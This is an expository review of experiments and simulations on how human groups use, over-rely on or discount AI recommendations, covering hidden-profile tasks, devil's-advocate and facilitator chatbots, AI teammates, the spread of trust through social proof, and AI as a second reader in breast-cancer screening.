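Psychologists study the problem with a puzzle called a hidden profile, in which all the facts together show which option is best, but each member holds only some of them, and those make another option look better. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) had 215 German-speaking students in 81 teams act as an airline's selection committee choosing among four pilots. Each pilot was described by ten facts, some favourable and some unfavourable. The best choice was a pilot called Gamma, but nobody could see this from their own information.

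| | Gamma | Each of the other three pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three members know | 1 for, 3 against | 4 for |
| Facts that each member alone knows | 2 for | 2 against |
| What one member sees | 3 for, 3 against | 4 for, 2 against |
| All ten facts | 7 for, 3 against | 4 for, 6 against |

Several things keep unshared facts out of the discussion. Only one member can mention an unshared fact, while any of the three can mention a shared one. If each member mentions 40 per cent of the facts they hold, a shared fact comes up 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³) and an unshared one 40 per cent of the time. When someone does mention an unshared fact, the others may give it less weight because they can't confirm it. Many groups also exchange few facts. They compare preferences and settle on the most popular option, and do so sooner if they agreed from the start.

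The 25 teams that worked without AI mentioned 58 per cent of the shared facts and 39 per cent of the unshared ones. Seven teams (28 per cent) chose Gamma, about the number expected from guessing. In six of those seven, at least one member had preferred Gamma before the discussion.

### Giving way to an apparent majority

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often gave an answer they could see was wrong after hearing several others give it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, cite research showing that the pressure to conform grows until about three people disagree with one person, then levels off. Someone who gives way may still privately disagree, which psychologists call compliance. The rest of the group can't tell compliance from real agreement. This can lead to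 what Irving Janis called "groupthink", in which the wish to agree stops a group from examining the alternatives.

Suppose three people see the same answer from an AI. The first to speak repeats it and the second agrees. The third has doubts, but now seems to be disagreeing with two colleagues as well as the AI. If both colleagues got their view from the AI, the group is counting one opinion three times. If the doubter says nothing, the others may take the silence for agreement and become more confident.

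A recommendation on everyone's screen also has the advantages of a shared fact, because anyone can bring it up and everyone can confirm it. Members may anchor on it and end up discussing whether there is enough reason to depart from it, which makes it harder for a doubter to persuade them than if they were discussing the case with no answer in front of them.

### One letter against a risk score

A hypothetical parole panel shows how these processes work together. The software predicts that a prisoner will reoffend, partly because the record includes a burglary conviction from last year. The three members have divided a long file between them, and only one has seen the letter reporting that an appeal court overturned the conviction.

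The chair starts with the prediction because everyone has it. A second member, who has read about the prisoner's earlier offences, says the prediction sounds right. The member who saw the letter must now decide whether to mention it, knowing that the software may already account for the appeal and that both colleagues seem satisfied. Even if this member speaks, the others haven't read the letter and may trust the official record more than a colleague's memory.

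Suppose the member mentions the letter 40 per cent of the time, about the rate for unshared facts in the teams that worked without AI, and that the others accept its importance half of the time. The panel then corrects the error in 20 per cent of cases. If one of the three, chosen at random, had decided alone after reading the same third of the file, the chance of having seen the letter would have been 33 per cent. The panel therefore does better than one of its own members only when

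chance of mentioning the fact × chance that the others accept it > 1/3

If both chances are 80 per cent, the panel corrects 64 per cent of such errors, nearly twice as many as the lone member does. If all three have read the letter, someone mentions it 78 per cent of the time even at the lower rate, and nobody needs persuading. Dividing a file saves work, but it leaves each part with a single reader, who may have to argue alone against the AI's recommendation.

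### An AI that knows only part of the story

Zercher and colleagues gave the other 56 teams a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. In half of these teams, three people worked with a chatbot that had all 40 facts and recommended Gamma. In the other half, the chatbot replaced the third member and had only that person's facts, so it recommended one of the weaker pilots. The teams did not know how many of the facts their chatbot had.

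| | Three people, no AI | Three people, AI with all the facts | Two people, AI with one member's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared facts mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |

Teams with the fully informed chatbot did much better, although nine of the 28 still chose someone other than the pilot it was set up to recommend. Teams with the partly informed chatbot brought up more of the unshared facts than teams without AI, but their choices were no better.

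Nine of the 22 teams whose discussions the researchers could analyse (41 per cent) picked the pilot that the partly informed chatbot wrongly recommended. Some would probably have picked that pilot anyway, since the chatbot and the people had many of the same facts. The other 13 teams rejected the recommendation, but only eight teams in this condition chose Gamma, the correct pilot, so at least five chose a different wrong pilot. In all eight teams that chose Gamma, at least one of the two people had preferred Gamma beforehand.

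Teams discussed the partly informed chatbot's unshared facts more than either person's, although the difference was clearly significant for only one of the two people. They questioned its answers more often than teams with the fully informed chatbot did, and reported less trust in it (3.21 versus 3.47 out of 5). Zercher and colleagues think this was because nobody could confirm what only the chatbot knew. Distrust helped some teams reject a bad recommendation, but it may also have led them to discount true facts they needed.

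### A devil's advocate

If people hesitate to object, a group can assign someone to do it. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of traditional devil's advocates. They are less persuasive than sincere dissenters because they argue for something they don't believe, and they may worry about how the rest of the group sees them. A language model in that role avoids the second weakness because it has no standing in the group to lose.

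Chiang and colleagues tested this with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. Each group judged whether eight defendants would reoffend. Members first made private predictions, then saw a risk model's prediction, discussed the case in a text chat and voted. The researchers had trained the model without any Black defendants who had few earlier offences, and it was right in 37.5 per cent of such cases, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others. The practice cases included no such defendants, so participants could not discover the weakness beforehand.

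Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions, all built on GPT-3.5. Each version argued against either the risk model's prediction or the view most members started with. It either posted three short challenges at the start or joined in throughout, replying whenever someone defended the position it opposed.

Only the version that argued against the risk model throughout the discussion raised accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). When each decision is scored as right or wrong, this is at most about seven percentage points, or roughly half a decision in eight. It was the only significant result among 12 comparisons between the four devil's advocate versions and having no devil's advocate. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result nearly half the time.

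None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions. Accuracy improved mainly for the kinds of defendants in the risk model's training data, not for those on whom the risk model did worst. The language model had the risk model's predictions but no information about how the risk model was trained, so it could not warn a group that a defendant was unlike those in the training data.

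Groups that argued with this version wrote about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate, but enjoyed the process less. They rated their own performance lowest, at an average of 4.11 out of 5, although the difference was significant only in comparison with groups whose devil's advocate had challenged the risk model once (4.42). They also found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did (3.82 against 4.41). An employer who chose a tool based on how staff rated their meetings might therefore reject the only version that showed any sign of a benefit.

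### Newer models as facilitators

The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old and sometimes repeated itself until people ignored it. A newer model might produce better arguments. Researchers have since included newer models in group discussions, but mostly in tasks where the group received no recommendation that could be wrong.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city to host a sporting event. The task was a hidden profile in which every member's own facts favoured the same wrong city. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, keeping track of the arguments and asking quiet members by name what they knew. It had no information about the cities. These groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61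 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39 per cent of those without help.

The groups with the AI facilitator made no better decisions. The best city won in 23 per cent of them and in 31 per cent of the groups without help, a difference that could easily be chance. A human facilitator (30 per cent) and a written reminder to share information (21 per cent) made no significant difference either. If the groups with the AI facilitator had added up the points for and against that they mentioned, 63 per cent would have chosen the best city. At least 40 per cent of them therefore mentioned enough facts to identify the best city and still chose a worse one. Mentioning a fact that refutes the wrong answer is evidently not enough when everyone already prefers that answer.

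Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on the devil's advocate experiment, had more success with GPT-5 in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Groups of three chose among three candidates for a faculty job, and GPT-5 followed the chat without being told who was best. It could summarise the discussion, prompt someone who had gone quiet, or suggest another candidate when agreement seemed too quick. Without it, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) agreed on the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did (56.5 per cent), whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

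The researchers did not test the three kinds of message separately, so the results don't show whether the counterarguments mattered. They also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the gain may therefore come from persuading the third member when the other two had already chosen the right candidate. The same push towards agreement could do harm when the majority is wrong.

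The two experiments also differed in participants' initial views. Córdova and colleagues' participants each had information that favoured a different candidate, so no majority was likely to form before they shared it, whereas Alsobay and colleagues' participants all leaned the same way. A committee that has just read the same wrong recommendation is probably closer to the second situation, where facilitation failed. The newer model, the smaller groups and the counterarguments could also explain the difference in results.

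### Support for a junior member

In many workplaces, the person who doubts a decision also has the least power. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. Different instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. Each group discussed one decision on its own and another with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

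With the counterarguments, both juniors and seniors were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome. Juniors' ratings of how safe they felt speaking rose from 3.67 to 4.08 on a seven-point scale, but the change was not significant. One junior said it helped not to be the only person with a different opinion.

In their 2026 study of 96 people in 24 groups, Lee and colleagues added a second way of using the AI. The junior could privately send it an objection, which it reworded and posted among its own counterarguments. The seniors did not know about this channel. The researchers expected it to make dissent safer, but juniors' sense of safety was 3.17 with the channel, compared with 4.25 when the study's groups had no AI. A human objection can be easier to dismiss when it seems to come from an AI. Juniors saw the seniors brush their points aside, and one senior explained, "It's an AI,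 so I just kind of ignored it."

The final decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time. The options had no correct answer, so neither study could measure accuracy or show that groups make fewer errors when the junior is more comfortable. The two studies are also not independent evidence, because the larger one appears to include the 12 groups from the earlier one. The juniors who worked with the counterarguments alone have exactly the same average safety score and spread in both papers.

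### Quiz teams with two AIs

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people with expertise and a reason to get the answer right. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams of at most three for two tournaments, so at least seven teams had more than one player. For part of each match, the players conferred and agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

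The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Always picking the better of the two AIs' answers, which nobody could do in practice, would have scored 77.6 per cent. The teams switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they could have done so, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9 per cent. These figures are much lower than those for the groups that judged defendants, but Gor and colleagues count over-reliance only where a team was right at first. In many of those cases the AIs were probably right as well, so the team had no wrong advice to resist.

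When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10 per cent of the time. When a team was wrong at first and one AI gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. People working alone with several AIs were also swayed by agreement, so discussing the decision with teammates does not remove the effect.

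The low error rates may be due more to the task and the players than to discussion. Experts often recognise a name they had forgotten when they see it, but people can rarely recognise a correct prediction about a defendant in the same way. The players also competed over several rounds and could learn which AIs to trust. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27 per cent of the time early on and 75 per cent later. No players worked alone with the same AIs, so the study cannot show whether having teammates helped players resist wrong answers.

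### Which features of discussion help

The best evidence of better decisions comes from a single experiment in which GPT-5 gave groups summaries, prompts and counterarguments, but those groups had no recommendation to resist. When an AI repeatedly challenged another AI's recommendation, the benefit was small and uncertain. Asking quiet members to contribute brings out more facts, but in the larger of the two facilitation experiments it did not lead to better choices.

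Other defences against a wrong recommendation are plausible but unproven. Members could write down their own answers before seeing the AI's, so that a doubter has an earlier answer to point to. A chair could ask each member for facts that the others lack before anyone mentions the recommendation, and could treat sincere objections differently from routine challenges. Having an AI relay members' objections anonymously looks less promising, at least when the rest of the group thinks the objections are the AI's own.

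Researchers could directly test whether discussion corrects a wrong AI recommendation. They would divide a case file among three people, show all three a wrong recommendation that one person's documents refute, and record whether that person notices the conflict, mentions it and persuades the others. They would also need a comparison group of people who each read the whole file and decide alone, because a panel that divides its reading could catch fewer errors than one careful reader.

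## When the AI is a member of the team

An AI that displays a risk score or posts counterarguments leaves the decision to the people. Some researchers have instead made the AI a member of the group, with its own turn to speak and sometimes a vote.

An AI's vote can matter a good deal in a small group. If two people and an AI decide a yes-or-no question by majority, the AI settles every case on which the people disagree. When each person is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree in 42 per cent of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). With four such people, the AI decides the outcome only when they split two against two, which happens in 26 per cent of cases. Some of the groups that predicted reoffending chose to let the algorithm break a tie, and counting the AI's vote would make this automatic.

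*Competent but Rigid* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studied committees of two people and an AI that ranked three English essays. The AI had equal standing and could discuss and vote like the others. In this "Wizard of Oz" study, a person secretly played part of the AI's role. Participants valued the AI's opinions but treated it as a secondary member, because it could not fully follow the discussion or build on it. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because two years later people in a text chat with a language model could hardly tell it from a human member.

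### Trust in the AI, in colleagues and in the team

A person working alone with an AI has only the AI to trust, but when two people work with one, each can trust the AI, the other person and the team as a whole to different degrees. Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024) treat these as separate relationships in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*.

Trust in an AI can differ from trust in the team that includes it. A doctor may distrust the software on a diagnostic panel but trust the panel because a colleague always checks the software's output. A doctor on another panel may think little of the colleagues and trust the panel only because the software is good. Both could give their panels the same high rating, although the first panel is much more likely to catch the software's errors.

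In *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) propose that people's trust in a teammate depends on how trustworthy (able, honest and concerned for the team) and how similar to themselves they judge that teammate to be. This trust has a cognitive part, based on competence and reliability, and an affective part, based on closeness. Trust in individual teammates then feeds into a shared trust in the team. Georganta and Ulfert expected people to see an AI teammate as less trustworthy and less similar to themselves than a human one, and the team's shared trust to be lower as a result.

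The researchers tested this with 247 pairs and 106 teams of three, mostly students, who planned a fitness app in a text chat. Each member held facts that the others lacked, and the team needed those facts to choose the right features. In some teams, one member had practised writing like a chatbot and played an AI. The researchers told that person's teammates that they were working with an AI.

| Average rating | Pairs, "AI" teammate | Pairs, human teammate | Threes, "AI" teammate | Threes, human teammate |
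|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in the teammate (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| Affective trust in the teammate (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.21 | 3.44 |
| Identification with the team (0 to 7) | 4.66 | 5.23 | 5.30 | 5.28 |

In the pairs, people had less cognitive trust in the supposed AI and identified less with the team. Neither difference appeared in the teams of three, and trust in the team as a whole did not differ significantly in either experiment. Teams with a supposed AI did the task about as well as the others.

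Georganta and Ulfert suggest that a second human changes how people see an AI teammate. Their evidence is weak because they found a significant effect in one experiment but not in the other, which does not show that the effects differ. For cognitive trust, a rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the experiments. They also use a statistical model to attribute the pairs' lower trust to the AI seeming less trustworthy. This explanation is doubtful because the correlation between having an AI teammate and perceived trustworthiness is only 0.01 in their table.

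Because a person wrote all of the AI's messages, the experiments measured how people respond to being told that a teammate is an AI. In an earlier study by the same two researchers, *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (2024), 127 people considered a hypothetical team that was about to gain a new member. They rated a new AI as less trustworthy than a new human. Neither study recorded whether people followed wrong advice.

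### An AI that takes up most of the conversation

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (July 2026), Nixon and colleagues studied how a real AI member affects conversation between the humans on a team. According to a critique by the consultant Graffius (2026), *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, they compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team spent 18 minutes discussing a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue by text chat. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, playing a teammate called "Clever Lamarr".

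The researchers used software to measure how closely each message related in meaning to earlier ones and how much new information it added. The AI talked the most, and its messages stayed close to its own earlier ones and added the least new information. Students in its teams responded less to each other than students in all-human teams did, and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt. These differences appeared almost immediately.

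If this happens generally, colleagues may be less likely to follow up on one another's doubts about a machine's answer. But the mountain rescue included no wrong recommendation to catch, and Graffius notes that the study lacked a strong measure of decision quality.

Graffius also points out that the two kinds of team had different numbers of humans. A student who divides replies evenly between two teammates sends all of them to people in an all-human team, but only half to a person when one teammate is an AI. The researchers used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but a chat between two people still works differently from a chat among three. They also did not vary how much the AI talked, so they can't show that its dominance made students feel less valued. Graffius concludes that the harm is specific to one talkative, repetitive AI in newly formed teams, and that a different AI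 might avoid it.

Other studies of participation disagree in ways that fit this reading. In *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), teams of two people and an AI took turns about as evenly as teams of three people, but their word counts were significantly more uneven. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI pilot talked less often and more briefly than all-human teams, and the AI pilot talked more than its human teammates. By contrast, *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) reports no significant difference between teams with and without an AI in how many messages people sent or how equally they took part.

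### Supportive and contrarian AIs

How an AI treats its teammates can matter as much as how often it speaks. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 905 people to groups of three, where each person's teammates were two humans, a human and an AI, or two AIs. Each group spent ten minutes discussing one of three tasks: ranking items by their importance for surviving a plane crash in winter, judging what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident, or inventing a film plot. Participants also did the task alone before and after the discussion.

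Each AI was either supportive, encouraging others and seeking agreement, or contrarian, questioning assumptions and disagreeing. To keep it from dominating, the researchers had it check the chat about every 25 seconds and post half the time, or about 12 messages in ten minutes, with no more than three in a row.

Nobody told the participants that a teammate might be an AI, and most did not notice. Afterwards, they labelled 30.8 per cent of the AI members as AI, but also 27.6 per cent of the humans.

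The table gives differences from all-human groups in standard deviations, for groups of two people and one AI.

| | One supportive AI | One contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|
| How safe people felt speaking up | no significant change | −0.67 |
| Quality of the discussion | +0.59 | −0.86 |
| Individual improvement on the survival task | no significant change | +0.85 |

Two researchers who did not know which groups had an AI rated the discussions. The results in the first two rows may not apply equally to all three tasks, because the tests' degrees of freedom (63 to 67) are about what a comparison within a single task would give.

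The contrarian AI made people feel less safe and worsened discussion, but people who had argued with it improved more on the survival task, the only task with a correct answer. The devil's advocate in the reoffending experiment had similarly mixed effects.

The AIs' knowledge, rather than their disagreement, may explain the gain. People also improved more than those in all-human groups (by 0.62) when both teammates were supportive AIs. The survival exercise is a classic of team training, and a language model may already know its expert ranking. Teams in the experiment by Zercher and colleagues likewise gained from a chatbot that had all the facts. Yan and colleagues gave their AIs no wrong answer to defend, so their results don't show how a friendly but mistaken AI would affect a group.

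They do suggest that its advice is hard to judge. A group that knows a member is an AI can discount its view, sometimes too much, as the seniors did in the study by Lee and colleagues. A group that doesn't know may count the AI's view as an independent human opinion. Such a group could also mistake agreement between two AIs built on the same model for agreement between two people.

### How reliance passes between colleagues

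Colleagues also affect how much a person relies on an AI that never speaks to the group. They may say that the AI is good, with or without evidence, or describe an answer that turned out to be right or wrong, which is evidence. People may also see colleagues accept the AI's answers without checking and come to think of this as normal. This last influence, which psychologists call "social proof", can change what people do without changing how accurate they think the AI is.

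Social loafing and social proof both reduce checking, the first because people expect someone else to check and the second because they see that nobody else does.

### A simulation of colleagues who watch one another

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (August 2026) separated these influences with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple decision-makers, called agents, follow fixed rules and affect one another. The simulation had no human participants, only 400 agents that each faced 100 tasks.

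For each task, an agent can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked or verify the answer. The AI may be right, partly right or wrong, which scores 1, ½ or 0. Each agent keeps a running estimate of how likely each outcome is, and its trust is the score it expects:

trust = P(right) + ½ × P(partly right)

The agent then works out a value for each option:

- solve alone = p − effort
- accept unchecked = trust − cost of using the AI
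- verify = P(right) + P(partly right) × ½(1 + m) + P(wrong) × e × p − cost of using the AI − cost of checking

Here p is the agent's chance of solving the task alone, e is its chance of spotting a wrong answer, and m is its chance of completing a partly right one. Verifying an answer is better than accepting it when errors are common and the agent is good at finding them, and worse when checking takes a lot of effort. Harder tasks take more effort to check.

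Agents choose each option with probability proportional to exp(10 × value). Small differences in value shift the odds, and when the differences are large, agents almost always choose the highest-value option.

After each task, the agent updates its estimate. It sees the true outcome if it verifies the AI's answer, but accepting the answer unchecked gives it a weaker and overly favorable signal, so a wrong answer can seem better than it is. An agent that stops checking therefore also stops learning about the AI's errors.

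In an invented example, an agent thinks the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, partly right 20 per cent and wrong 20 per cent. The agent has an even chance of solving the task alone, of spotting a wrong answer and of completing a partly right one. Effort subtracts 0.10 from the value of solving the task alone and 0.14 from the value of verifying the AI's answer. Using the AI takes no effort. Solving alone is then worth 0.40, accepting the AI's answer 0.70 and verifying it 0.66. The agent accepts 58 per cent of the time, verifies 39 per cent and works alone 3 per cent.

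When the agent can see what others did, Biswas adds s × π to the value of accepting the AI's output unchecked, where π is the share of neighbours who did so in the previous round and s is the strength of social proof. Suppose s is 0.3 and all the neighbours have the same beliefs and skills.

| Round | Neighbours who accepted unchecked last time | Chance of accepting unchecked | Chance of verifying |
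|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not visible | 58% | 39% |
| 2 | 58% | 89% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 95% | 4% |
| 4 | 95% | 96% | 4% |

Checking almost disappears within three rounds, although nobody's opinion of the AI has changed and the AI is no better than before.

### Why connection alone is not enough

Biswas compared this with networks in which agents learned from one another's results but did not treat unchecked use as normal. Some networks linked agents at random, and others had a few hubs with many connections. In some, agents also counted each source only once, so they did not count a well-connected agent's experience several times.

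None of this changed the overall level of over-reliance. Most experiments measure over-reliance as a rate, but Biswas averages a score over decisions, counting 1 for each wrong answer accepted unchecked and ½ for each partly right one. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the score was 0.30 or 0.31 in all four kinds of network. Adding social proof raised it to about 0.51 in each.

Averaging explains why connection had so little effect. If one colleague's trust in the AI is 0.4 and another's is 0.8, and each moves halfway towards the other, both end at 0.6, which was already their average. Sharing experience makes people's trust more alike without changing the average, as long as everyone draws on similar experience and nobody with unusual views has extra influence.

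The exception is a group whose best-connected members pass on their opinions instead of their results. When these members started out with little trust in the AI, over-reliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272. When they started out trusting it, everyone's trust rose slightly but behaviour changed little, because most agents were already accepting the AI's answers. Where people already check too little, a respected sceptic may therefore reduce over-reliance more than an enthusiast increases it.

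When Biswas raised the strength of social proof from 0 to 0.3, the share of answers that agents verified fell from 29 per cent to 4 per cent. At 0.6 it was 0.2 per cent. If two agents received the same answer and chose independently, at least one would check it about 50 per cent of the time without social proof and about 8 per cent of the time at a strength of 0.3, so a second person adds very little when hardly anyone checks.

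A simplified version with two options, accepting and being careful, shows when a group could get stuck in a bad habit. The share u who accept unchecked settles where

u = σ(θ(su − c))

Here c is the advantage of being careful, θ is how sharply people respond to differences in value (10 in the main simulation), and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The curve's steepest slope is ¼, so a rise of one point in u can raise the next round's share by at most θs/4 points. The same group can settle into either careful or careless habits, depending on where it starts, only if θs is above 4. In the full simulation θs reached 6, but groups that began with high trust still ended in the same place as groups that began with low trust. Biswas attributes this to differences between agents and to chance, which smooth the change. Checking therefore declined gradually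 as social proof grew stronger, without a sudden collapse that a manager might notice.

### What restores checking in the simulation

Biswas then tested three remedies with a poor AI, hard tasks and s set to 0.3. Regret is the value agents lose compared with always choosing the best option.

| Remedy | Answers verified | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Show agents when their neighbours verify | 100% | 0.07 |
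| Reduce the influence of unchecked use by 40 per cent | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cut the cost of checking by three quarters | 12% | 0.24 |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model's settings. Visible verification had an influence of 1.0, compared with 0.3 for unchecked use, and Biswas notes that a weaker influence for visible verification restored checking only partly. In a real workplace, the two might influence people equally, or not at all.

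The simulation shows what would happen if colleagues influenced one another in this way. Biswas chose the strength of social proof instead of measuring it, and held the quality of the AI and the network of contacts fixed, although a real AI may improve and people can change whom they listen to. Biswas proposes testing the main prediction in a workplace by varying whether people see their colleagues verify answers or accept them unchecked.

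### Experiments on whether trust spreads

Experiments with people have so far looked more at whether they trust AI than at whether they check its work. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) describes an online experiment and an observational study with money at stake. In both, people trusted an AI more when a human teammate trusted it more, but this link disappeared when they saw the teammate as less trustworthy. That fits the view that trust in a teammate and trust in an AI are separate kinds of trust.

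The evidence that teammates influence each other is weaker for behaviour than for opinion. The online experiment measured how trustworthy the AI seemed, while the evidence on what people did comes from an observational study. Such a study cannot easily rule out that two teammates working with the same good AI each came to rely on it independently.

Researchers can get around this by having a teammate follow a script. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 people played a resource-allocation game with an AI and a confederate (someone working for the researchers) who expressed high, neutral or low trust in the AI. The study examined how much participants copied their teammates' words, which does not show whether they followed the AI more often.

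Duan et al. found that distrust spread more easily than trust. Forty people worked in teams of two humans and an AI, flying simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft, and each team worked alongside another. Within a team, people developed trust and distrust in the AI by working with it directly. Between teams, people were more vulnerable to distrust passed on by word of mouth. They also favoured their own team when judging whoever had spread the trust or distrust.

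Forty people in linked teams are too few to settle the question, but the result is in the opposite direction from the simulation's. A team could reject good advice after hearing complaints about an AI, and the same team could accept bad advice after seeing colleagues accept the AI's answers unchecked. Which effect is stronger may depend on how often people notice the AI's mistakes, because they can't complain about errors they miss.

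## Rules that already require two people: cancer screening and biometric identification

European breast-screening programmes have long had two people read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). An EU law will soon require two people to confirm certain identifications made by facial recognition and similar systems. Screening provides much better evidence, because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer.

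### How double reading works

A Swedish screening programme with two readers finds cancer in about five of every 1,000 women, so readers see mostly normal images and can easily miss a cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At the Swedish programme's detection rate, the second reader accounts for roughly one cancer in eleven.

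Under Swedish guidelines, two radiologists each pass an image as normal or flag it as suspicious. If both pass it, the woman gets a normal result. If either flags it, two radiologists, not necessarily the same ones, hold a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall her for further tests.

Screening centres differ in whether readers see each other's verdicts and in which cases they discuss. At the Stockholm hospital described below, neither reader sees the other's verdict. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second reader sees the first reader's verdict. In laboratory experiments with this arrangement, inspectors have sometimes searched less carefully after a reliable partner. Some British centres discuss only the images on which readers disagree, and others discuss every proposed recall.

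Many programmes are short of radiologists, so researchers have tried using AI to replace one reader, to act as an extra reader, and to decide which images two people need to read.

### An AI among the readers in Stockholm

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, reported on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with 55,581 women at one hospital. Two radiologists and an AI read every image, and the radiologists saw neither each other's verdicts nor the AI's. Any flag led to a consensus discussion, where the two radiologists on the panel could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked. (Lunit, which makes the software, reimbursed the hospital's costs.)

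Because all three read every image, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| Readers | Images flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI led to more flags and more detected cancers, but slightly fewer recalls, because the panels dismissed most of the extra flags. The AI alone detected almost as many cancers as two radiologists and led to about half as many recalls.

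### What the panels did with the AI's flags

If groups of experts trusted the machine too much, these panels should have recalled many women when only the AI had flagged their images. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis of 54,991 women by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, sorted the images by who had flagged them. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

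| Who flagged the image | Images | Panel recalled the woman | Cancer among women recalled | Cancer found per 100 images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| The AI only | 1,886 | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 632 | 38.6% | 25.0% | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.3 |

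Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman when only one radiologist had flagged her image as when only the AI had. Yet the women recalled on the AI's flag alone were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled on a single radiologist's flag. Panels also gave little weight to a negative AI result. They recalled more than half of the women flagged by both radiologists but not by the AI, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer.

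The gap between 22 and 3.4 per cent exaggerates the panels' apparent under-reliance on the AI. A panel that recalls only the most alarming images will find cancer in a large share of them, however good its judgement about the rest. If the panels had recalled women on the AI's flag alone as often as on a single radiologist's, they would have recalled about 181 more women. Six cancers among those women would have made the extra recalls as productive as the ones based on a single radiologist's flag. The trial cannot show whether there were six, because women whom the panels did not recall had no further tests.

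Dembrower and colleagues suggest that panels were "nudged towards a negative decision" by knowing that two colleagues had already seen nothing, which would make the trial understate the AI's ability to find cancer. Any image flagged by only one of the three readers had two votes against it, but both votes came from people only when the AI had flagged it. According to *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the researchers also say the AI may pick up signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. The panel would then have had less evidence to judge, however much it trusted the AI. The researchers planned to look for later cancers among the women the panels had cleared.

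### The cancers that British panels dismissed

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) already had 39 months of follow-up, using the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. The study compared the two original readers with the first reader plus an AI from Google. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then discussed every case that each centre's rules would have sent to a panel, but the decisions did not affect anyone's care.

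The researchers counted a woman as a cancer case if her cancer was found at the screening, before the next screening, or at the next screening about three years later.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before discussion | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after discussion | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women cleared before discussion | 91.3% | 88.2% |
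| Healthy women cleared after discussion | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Cases that needed discussion | 3,449 | 5,283 |

Before discussion, the side with the AI led by almost ten points in cancers flagged. Discussion reduced that lead to about one point, but the panels also cleared roughly 3,900 healthy women whom the AI or the first reader had flagged.

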